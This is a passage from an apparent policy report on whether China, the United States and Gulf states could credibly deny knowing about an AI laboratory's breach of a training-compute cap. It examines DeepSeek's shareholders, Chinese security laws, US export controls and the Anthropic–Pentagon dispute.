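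The fund may lose this right, because DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai and would have to become a joint-stock company to do so. In a joint-stock company, only shareholders who have held at least 3% for 180 days have a default right to inspect the books. The fund would fall far short of that threshold, although a listing would also require DeepSeek to publish a prospectus and regular accounts.

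The state that owns the fund also decides whether DeepSeek may offer a chatbot to the public and whether it may list its shares. So DeepSeek would probably answer a casual question from the fund's manager more fully than the same question from another shareholder with a 0.28% stake.

It is odd that DeepSeek gave its best terms to an investor whose money it barely needed. Perhaps officials wanted direct access to the company and Liang thought it wise to agree. Or the national fund might have had a rule against holding shares through layered structures. Some state investors do, and one stayed out of DeepSeek's next round for that reason, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. In that case the fund would hold its shares directly because of its rule rather than as part of a plan to watch DeepSeek, but it would still have the right to see the invoices.

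### The October round

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. In July it told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because online reports of Liang's remarks to earlier investors had frustrated him, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026). Talks later resumed, and by the end of October the company had raised about 105.5 billion yuan. That valued it at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

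The register changed on 17 November. The percentages below come from 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Mostly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | Investors from the October round; Liang's company runs it |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | Investors from the June round; Liang's company runs it |
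| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state |

Liang's direct and indirect holdings total about 67.42%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), which implies that he owns more than four-fifths of Ningbo Cheng'en. His control extends beyond his ownership because one company, 99% owned by Liang, manages both investor partnerships, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). If he also directs Ningbo Cheng'en, the national fund is the only shareholder whose votes he does not control.

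The national fund's new shares were 0.16% of DeepSeek, worth about 1 billion yuan at the round's valuation, so it seems to have invested the same amount again. This time China Mobile, China Telecom and the state-backed broker Citic Securities also invested. 刘 put the state-backed share of the money at 27%, compared with roughly 2% in June. The state-backed investors supplied about 28 billion yuan in total, which bought a little under 5% of DeepSeek.

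Nearly all of that money came without voting rights. China Mobile's investment arm contributed 7.65% of the new partnership's capital, equivalent to a stake of about 1.3% in DeepSeek. That is more than three times the national fund's holding, yet China Mobile has no vote at DeepSeek. 杨 reported that DeepSeek vetted investors, gave them little information about itself, and told those who wanted different terms that there was nothing to negotiate.

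China Mobile and China Telecom could learn more about DeepSeek by selling to it than by investing in it. Both operate large data centres. If DeepSeek rented space in one for a big training run, the operator would know how many servers it was hosting and how much electricity they used, even if it owned no shares in DeepSeek.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Other Chinese developers have taken different mixes of state and private money. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, raised money from city governments. In March 2025 it raised about 1 billion yuan from investors that included Hangzhou's state funds, then 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. MiniMax's early backers included Alibaba and Tencent, and its founder holds shares with extra votes. Alibaba reported that it owned about 36% of Moonshot in March 2024.

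Moonshot's largest known outside influence was Alibaba, another private company. Officials who wanted something from Moonshot could have asked Alibaba, which has strong reasons to stay on good terms with them. The register would not show this influence as a state holding.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now publish audited accounts. Foreign governments can therefore see how much the two companies spend on computing, which they cannot do for DeepSeek. This disclosure may be a better safeguard than the absence of state shareholders, because a company would need false records or its auditors' help to conceal a very large training run.

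### Ownership and control

Long before these rounds, the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that whether the state owns a large Chinese company is a poor guide to its autonomy. Successful state-owned and private companies both receive subsidies, need officials' goodwill to enter markets, and help carry out state policy. They found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms belonged, or had belonged, to political bodies such as people's congresses. They also thought the state had more trouble controlling the companies it owned than outsiders supposed.

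Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai think the boundary has blurred further since then. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), they argued that the Party now puts its political survival ahead of economic growth when it deals with business. As evidence, they cited the spread of Party organisations and state shareholdings in private firms, and the pressure on entrepreneurs to show loyalty. On this view, the absence of a state shareholder is very weak evidence that a laboratory is independent of the state.

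There is decent evidence, though, that private firms can keep the state at a distance and want to. In a field experiment for *Investing with the Government* (2024), Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu showed Chinese fund managers profiles of hypothetical investors with randomly varied details. They promised to use the managers' answers to match them with real investors, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best performers disliked them most. The main reason seems to have been fear of political interference in their decisions. The experiment covered venture capital and private equity funds, so the result applies to AI laboratories only by analogy, but DeepSeek's terms fit it well. Liang accepted a great deal of state money in October, almost all of it without voting rights.

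DeepSeek has also departed from officials' wishes on chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek seems to have tried to do so, but after repeated technical failures it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Fund managers avoid government investors because those investors sometimes interfere, and they are able to avoid them because the state does not always get its way. But the examples of independence are about commercial choices, namely whose money to take and which chips to use, so they are weak evidence of how Liang would respond if a security official told him to train a model in secret.

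### What a shareholder could have known

Suppose DeepSeek were to exceed an international cap on training compute, and Beijing denied having known. The national fund's stake would undermine a claim that the government had no way of finding out, because the fund had the right to ask for the invoices, but it would not prove that the government knew. The fund might never have used that right, or its staff might have seen payments for chips and power and taken them for the cost of serving DeepSeek's many users. Even a fund manager who understood the payments might not have told the officials responsible for the agreement.

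The stake would be even weaker evidence that Beijing had ordered the run. State holdings in private companies are very common in China. Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Zheng Song and Xin Wang found in *The Rise of State-Connected Private Owners in China* (2020) that the number of private owners with direct equity ties to the state almost tripled between 2000 and 2019. A laboratory that broke the cap for its own reasons could therefore easily have a state shareholder. A government planning a deniable breach would also do better to choose a laboratory with no state shareholders and give its instructions in person.

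Investigators would learn more from how the fund used its rights. If it had requested and received DeepSeek's computing bills during the run and raised no objection, the claim of ignorance would be much harder to believe.

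## What Chinese security law can require of a company

China's security laws let officials make demands of a laboratory even if the state owns no part of it. Foreign governments often cite these laws as proof that a Chinese company cannot refuse the state. But being able to compel a company is different from knowing what it is doing, so the laws alone do not disprove a government's claim that it was unaware of a training run.

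### Five laws and their penalties

The best known of these laws is the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to protect intelligence secrets they know of. Officers with approval and the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people and examine or take files. They may also requisition buildings and communications equipment and install their own equipment, as long as they pay for the use and return everything afterwards.

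The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, gives state security officers similar powers when they investigate spying. The legal definition of espionage had covered state secrets and intelligence, and the revision extended it to any documents, data or materials related to national security interests. The US government's counterintelligence centre warned that ordinary business activities could now count as spying (NCSC, 2023).

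The Data Security Law also requires companies to cooperate when police or state security officers collect data to protect national security or investigate a crime (translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who owns or runs a network to give the same agencies technical support. Its latest amendments, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The article provides for state support for algorithms and computing power and calls for closer monitoring of risks, but it does not require developers to report training runs.

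| Law | Who may make demands | What they may demand | Company's duty of secrecy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | State security, police and military intelligence agencies | Assistance, files, entry, use of buildings and equipment | Protect intelligence secrets | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction or leaks, or prosecution |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | State security agencies | Evidence, data, inspection of devices | Protect state and counter-espionage secrets | Data-law fines for withholding data; up to 10 days' detention for obstruction |
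| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security agencies | Data for security or criminal cases | Only under the separate state-secrets law | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, plus fines on managers |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended 2025) | Police and state security agencies; regulators for inspections | Technical support; cooperation with inspections | Only under the separate state-secrets law | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in the 2016 text |
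| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Governments from county level up, after a mobilisation order | Civilian equipment, sites and supplies | Only under the separate state-secrets law | Forced compliance and a fine |

The fine in the Cybersecurity Law probably still applies. CSET's translation of the amended law omits it. But the amending decision, which appears in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), moved only one other item out of the same article and repealed nothing else in it.

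The largest of these fines is about $74,000, which would not trouble a company such as DeepSeek. Managers have more reason to fear detention, or the loss of a licence that the company needs for its main business.

None of the five laws clearly empowers an official to order a company to train a model in peacetime. They mostly give the state information and access. The intelligence law lets the agencies form "cooperative relations" with organisations and entrust work to them, but that wording suggests an arrangement that both sides accept. The mobilisation law comes closest, because under it a government could requisition a data centre and penalise a company that refused military orders, but only after the legislature's standing committee had decided on a general or partial mobilisation and the president had issued the order. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defence Law made threats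 to China's "development interests" a ground for mobilisation, and that phrase can be read very broadly. Even so, a government that had formally mobilised its economy could hardly claim that a laboratory had acted alone.

The secrecy rules might matter more after a breach than before it. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in mainland China to give stored data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Fines run up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing China's own police. A laboratory that had acted alone would need official approval to give foreign investigators the server logs showing that its government was not involved. If the order had come from Beijing, an engineer could not safely tell them so. Carlsson (2025) pointed out in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a study for Sweden's national China centre, that the secrecy laws already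 discourage companies from making thorough checks for their foreign partners.

### The argument over Huawei

In May 2018 Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, gave American regulators an opinion from Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, which argued that no Chinese law allowed the authorities to make a manufacturer plant backdoors (hidden routes into a network) in its equipment. Zhong Lun added that the intelligence law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and staff outside China. The firm later told the Financial Times that the law did not compel "malicious activities", and that such activities would in any case violate the constitution's protection of privacy.

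Other lawyers in Beijing disagreed. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale, told the newspaper that the backdoor argument was "disingenuous" because it avoided the broader issue of how Huawei must cooperate with intelligence work. Wang Congwei of the Jingshi law firm said Huawei could not refuse. There were also doubts about how independent the advice was. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* noted that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei's publicity in Poland had also presented a review by the British firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, although the review contained a disclaimer that it should not be treated as an opinion on Chinese law.

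Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, wrote the fullest reply. *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (Clarke 2019) examines the firm's opinion over more than ten pages and finds it unconvincing. Its main objection is that a close reading of the statutes misses the point because, as Kania and Laskai also noted, a company has no independent court in which to challenge an order. The intelligence law lets companies complain about officers who exceed their powers, and it forbids retaliation, but complaints go to other organs of the same state. However, Jacques deLisle, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei.

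Foreign commentators have often read much more into the intelligence law than it contains. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, described Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal the world's secrets. Jeremy Daum, who edits the translation site China Law Translate, argued against such readings in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) and doubted that the legislature ever meant Article 7 to make people gather intelligence. The law penalises obstruction but sets no penalty for failing to help. The help must also be "in accordance with law", which may mean that it has to comply with other statutes, such as the one on personal data. The law never defines intelligence, and the best clue to its meaning is Article 11, which covers information on foreign-linked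 threats to national security.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended, and saw signs that the drafters wanted to shift citizens' duties from defending against foreign spies to helping Chinese ones. The vague wording can support both Daum's narrow reading and Tanner's broad one, and Chinese security officers rather than foreign lawyers would choose between them.

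Despite their differences, Daum and Clarke both think a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the police or the security services, whatever the statute contains. Carlsson agrees that refusal is hard because of basic power relations and custom, and that the 2017 law mostly confirmed existing practice. If they are right, the intelligence law is weak evidence in a dispute over an AI breach. An accuser cannot prove that Beijing ordered a run by quoting Article 7, nor can Beijing disprove it by pointing out that no statute would have authorised the order.

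Zhong Lun's point about territory could matter more for AI than it did for Huawei, because Chinese companies rent data centres in South-East Asia. In Carlsson's reading, the law can cover a whole corporate group because a parent in China can instruct its foreign subsidiaries. Moving a training run to Malaysia would take it further from Chinese inspectors, but Chinese officials would still have power over the company.

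### What regulators can see of a training run

Chinese regulators learn about AI models mainly when companies want to launch them. Since 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, developers that offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion have also had to pass a security assessment and register their models. They submit evidence on their training data and on how the model answers sensitive questions. On the application form, they reportedly also have to describe the computing resources used for training. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

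Those rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model for a hundred days before it has to file anything, and a model meant only for its own engineers or for the army may never be registered. Even if the form includes a question about computing, a truthful answer would reveal a breach only after the laboratory had finished the model.

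Rules from 2021 also require a company that learns of a security vulnerability in its product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso's Atlantic Council study *Sleight of Hand* (2023) traced how such reports reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told its American maintainers first. The industry ministry suspended a security partnership with the business for six months because it had been slow to report the flaw.

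Vulnerability reports do not cover how much computing a laboratory uses, so they would not reveal a training run. But the reporting rules show that Chinese officials could also require companies to report large training runs, and could enforce that duty against a giant company. This makes it harder to accept any claim by the Chinese government that it did not know about a run.

State employees would probably see parts of a very large run anyway. The 350,000 chips in the opening example and their cooling would draw something like 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. State-owned companies operate China's power grids, and planning officials review the energy use of big new projects. Grid staff and officials would know that the data centre existed and how much power it drew, but they might mistake the run for ordinary service to users, as a shareholder reading DeepSeek's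 invoices might.

Inspectors could learn more by visiting the company. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to cooperate with lawful inspections and to keep certain network logs for at least six months, which is long enough to help an investigator who arrives soon after a run ends. Article 32 bars regulators from using what they learn through cybersecurity work for any other purpose. An inspector who found an illegal run might therefore have a legal excuse for not telling the officials responsible for the treaty, but the article probably wouldn't stop an inspector from reporting the run to superiors who wanted to know.

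### Whether Beijing can stop any company it wishes

The usual example of Beijing's power over private business is Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma controlled. In November 2020, ten days after Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's imminent share sale, which would have been the largest in history at about $34 billion. Beijing went further in an AI case in April 2026, when China's state planning commission ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion. Manus makes AI agents, and its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore.

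In both cases officials acted late. The securities regulator had approved Ant's share sale less than two weeks before the exchange suspended it. Manus had left China and agreed to be sold before the commerce ministry announced a review in January 2026. These episodes are good evidence that China's leaders can stop a company once they decide to, but they also suggest that large companies can make a lot of progress on their plans before the leaders pay attention.

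Bitcoin mining is a better test for AI because miners also run warehouses of specialised chips on enormous amounts of electricity. China banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of world mining at zero that July and August and about 22% in September. Some miners had probably hidden their locations over the summer and then stopped. Miners can spread out over hundreds of small sites, which is much harder for a laboratory whose chips have to exchange data constantly during training. Still, the ban had the leadership's full support and failed to end mining.

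Local governments are part of the reason. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Provinces and cities now compete for AI companies and data centres. A mayor whose city had helped pay for a laboratory would likewise have good reason not to ask about an oversized training run, or not to report it.

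National regulators can miss things too. In 2023 outside researchers, rather than regulators, exposed how the shopping app Pinduoduo, which had hundreds of millions of users, had exploited flaws in Android phones to spy on its customers and on rival apps. Enforcement against AI companies tends to come in campaigns. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, mostly over problems such as face-swapping tools and unregistered services. These problems are visible to anyone who uses the products, but a training run is not.

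The regulators are also not independent of the Party leadership. An agency that found a breach would have to drop the matter if its superiors wanted the run to continue, so foreign governments would have little reason to trust its assurance that it had inspected a laboratory and found nothing. But an agency may also keep quiet because it expects trouble for reporting bad news about a favoured company, so leaders in Beijing who plead ignorance might be telling the truth.

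The record of weak enforcement makes it believable that Beijing could be unaware of a run for some months, particularly if a city government was protecting the laboratory. It gives much less support to a claim that Beijing knew about the run and could not stop it. Chinese leaders who knew where the chips were could send police to the building or have the grid company cut its power. If the chips were in Malaysia, they could still pressure the founders, as Manus found after its move to Singapore.

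## How far the United States and other governments direct their AI companies

American officials have fewer ways than Chinese ones to find out about a training run, but in June 2026 they got a leading developer to withdraw two models almost immediately. The developer was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

### What Washington can find out

An official could not lawfully use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to learn how much computing OpenAI had put into its latest model, because the target must be a foreigner outside the United States. The section lets the government make communications companies hand over such people's messages. The wording Congress adopted in 2024 also covers other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, which probably includes many data centres. Recipients must keep the orders secret.

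The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, is better suited to the job because it lets the president collect information from industry. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the act that made developers report any training run, planned or under way, of more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the cap in the opening example, so a laboratory preparing to break the cap would have had to tell the Commerce Department first. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

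Since then, the US government has been able to claim more credibly that it did not know about a training run, because it gave up its best way of finding out, though a rival could fairly reply that the government chose not to know.

### What it can order and what it can buy

The Defense Production Act also lets the government make a company accept its orders and fill them ahead of everyone else's. The Pentagon gives this priority to roughly 300,000 orders a year. A company that wilfully refuses one risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison. It is unclear whether the government could use the act to make a laboratory train a model it did not want to train. The regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, and courts have stopped presidents who exceeded their powers over industry. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Harry Truman give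 back the steel mills he had seized during a labour dispute.

Paying a laboratory is simpler than compelling it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If spent in full, each would be worth more than a third of the combined value of all the priced AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues found the Chinese army had awarded in two years. A classified contract also comes with the cleared staff and legal duty of silence that a government would need for a secret training run.

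The US government has also begun to take shares in companies, though so far not in AI laboratories. In June 2025 it took a special share in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. That September US Steel dropped a plan to wind down work at a mill in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the veto.

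The Intel deal of August 2025 was much bigger but gave the government much less say. The US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, mostly out of grants it had already promised, for about 10% of the chipmaker, some 25 times the percentage of DeepSeek that the Chinese national fund holds. It got no board seat and no special right to information, whereas the Chinese fund can ask to see DeepSeek's invoices. The US government also promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

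Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading company give 5% to American sovereign funds. Neither idea appears to have led to a deal yet. If one does, American officials will find it harder to treat a 0.39% holding in DeepSeek as proof of state control.

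### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted those prohibitions relaxed. In February 2026, according to press reports, officials threatened either to compel the company to comply under the Defense Production Act or to blacklist it. Anthropic publicly refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars Claude from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for the department. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the next day, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

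The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority stressed that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

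The technology industry association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

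So an American developer can refuse the military openly, sue it, and win at least part of the case. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing the same. Still, Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon short one supplier for only about a day. Outsiders also cannot tell from one company's public refusal what another has accepted in private.

### Two models withdrawn

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, decides which models qualify,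 using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence. An article in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without a plausible basis in statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its statutory power over exports to restrict Mythos and Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. The models went offline before a court had ruled on the order, and they returned on 1 July.

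OpenAI was more careful. On 26 June it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime in all but name. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress took much the same view in August, and again in Lawfare, where his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a new de facto licensing system.

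Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the real motive was the feud with Anthropic. That is possible, though Conner acknowledged that another administration might have done the same to Mythos. For an AI limit, the motive matters less than the speed. Washington used a letter and a law written for other purposes to stop public use of a leading company's best models within a day.

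It did not stop any training, as far as is publicly known. Export controls might let the government do so, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export, and the laboratories employ many foreign researchers. But officials would first have to know that a forbidden training run was under way.

It is unclear whether the framework will help them know. Officials finished it in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but have not published it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about it, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'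 Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as the companies policing themselves.

### Whether only American companies would be bound

Some American opponents of an AI limit argue that only their side would keep it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article from the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that companies in the United States and its allies will more or less obey treaties because the rule of law stands behind them, while Communist Party members will make sure that companies in China do not. In their view, Beijing favours arms control because it understands this difference and intends to cheat, and it would also gain from a general slowdown because it is behind. They cite German breaches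 of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements as precedents, and they want Washington to deny China chips instead of negotiating.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* offers a milder version. It favours talks but warns that binding limits hold back whichever party honours them.

Little direct evidence supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim about Beijing's intentions. They point to China's conduct under trade agreements and to other governments' conduct under arms treaties. This history is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what China's leaders would do about AI. Their claim about the United States is easier to test, because there is a long record of how American companies respond to legally doubtful government requests.

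In October 2001 George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Large telephone companies helped, although federal law appeared to forbid it. At least one, Qwest, reportedly refused, but the public did not hear about that either. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, having held the story for about a year. Customers sued the companies, Congress granted them immunity in 2008, and the courts threw out the cases. The rule of law did not prevent private companies from joining a secret programme, and a leak exposed it only after four years, much longer than the hundred days a forbidden training run might take.

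The government's secrecy powers have not shrunk since then. People with security clearances can go to prison for revealing classified work. The Pentagon can keep its most sensitive programmes from all but a few members of Congress, and it can ask judges to dismiss lawsuits that would expose state secrets.

A president can also decline to enforce a law. Congress passed a law in 2024 that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then had the Justice Department hold off enforcing it for most of a year while he looked for a buyer. The attorney general told Apple, Google and other companies in letters that they had incurred no liability by carrying the app. Those letters became public only because someone sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act. An administration that wanted to tolerate a breach of an AI limit could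 write similar letters.

A treaty does not automatically bind American companies. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many treaties have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. Even then, courts might strike down the law for some kinds of model. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argued that recent Supreme Court rulings leave Washington only a narrow path to regulating models whose developers publish the weights. The United States could therefore breach an AI treaty involuntarily if a company persuaded a judge to suspend the limit. The American government's excuse would come with a public court record, unlike a similar excuse from China.

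The asymmetry is real but smaller than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. An engineer, a journalist or a rival company would be more likely to expose a secret breach ordered by the American government than one ordered by the Chinese government. The risk of exposure would probably be highest after the model was finished. An American president who found a limit intolerable could also withdraw from the agreement, as Trump did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, which would be easier than cheating.

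Dodge and Hochberg's own account of the June letter also fits badly with their picture of a Washington that only a treaty would hold back. It describes the Commerce Department restraining America's own leading developer with no treaty in force. (They credit Claude, Anthropic's model, with writing most of that part of the article.)

### Whether Beijing would believe an American denial

If an American laboratory broke a cap and the US government claimed not to have known, Chinese officials could point to much of the same evidence that American officials cite about China. Four laboratories have had large Pentagon contracts. A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir lieutenant colonels in its reserve. In the Hesai case, a judge accepted a test based on what a company makes and which agencies support it. Most leading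 American AI developers would probably count as military companies under that test.

Chinese officials already suspect American technology companies of serving the American state. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. There is history behind the suspicion. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how internet companies supplied data to the NSA, and the CIA secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines.

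After what it did to Anthropic in June, Washington would find it very hard to claim that it had known about a training run but could not stop it, unless a court had publicly blocked it from acting. A claim of ignorance might well be true, because no federal rule now requires developers to report their training runs. But Chinese officials would have trouble believing it, since the June order invites developers to consult the government about models still under development, and outsiders cannot see who has done so. Publishing the framework would help a little. A reporting duty would help more with enforcement, but Washington could then no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

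The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of Anthropic's independence than any official's statement could be. If Anthropic exceeded a cap, Beijing would have some reason to believe the company had acted alone. The same reasoning does not apply to OpenAI, which took the contract.

### Developers that belong to Gulf rulers

In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, rulers own or chair the main AI developers, so their governments would find it much harder to deny involvement in a breach. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the company. If Humain broke a cap, the Saudi government could deny involvement only by claiming that the prime minister did not know what the company was doing.

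The Emirati case is slightly less clear. The Technology Innovation Institute, which trained the Falcon models, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. G42, the UAE's largest AI company, has outside shareholders, including Microsoft, but its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. The government could say that G42 has foreign investors and its own management, but few people would find that persuasive.

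These developers have also been far below any likely limit. Training Falcon 180B in 2023 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/250 of the cap in the opening example. This figure uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (piece of text) in the training data, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens. The developers also depend on American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

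Responsibility for a breach would be harder to settle if the developer were a foreign tenant rather than a Gulf company. OpenAI and G42 are building a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. If an American laboratory trained a forbidden model there, the Emirati government could say it only supplied the building and the power, and Washington could say the chips were outside its territory. Neither claim would be very convincing, because G42 would know how much power its tenant was drawing and Washington would know from its export licences how many chips were there.

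## Plausible deniability in theory and in state-sponsored hacking

Washington and Abu Dhabi might deny responsibility for the tenant's model anyway, because governments often gain from denials that few people believe. Scholars have mostly studied such denials in covert action, where a state secretly intervenes in another country. Hacking is a closer comparison to a rogue AI laboratory, because several governments now use private companies to do it.

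### A directive from 1948

Plausible deniability means arranging an act so that its sponsor can credibly deny responsibility. The practice is old, but the classic wording comes from NSC 10/2, a US National Security Council directive of June 1948. It told the CIA to run covert operations against hostile states, and to plan them so that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them".

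The directive protected the government as a whole, but officials came to use plausible deniability to protect the president as well. The political scientist Michael Poznansky separated the two uses in *Revisiting Plausible Deniability* (2022). In his state model, a government denies to other states that it sponsored an operation, mostly for international reasons, and the truth can leak from many places. In his executive model, subordinates shield a leader from blame at home. Fewer people can expose the leader, because only close aides know what the leader knew. However, this kind of secrecy is hard to reconcile with democracy.

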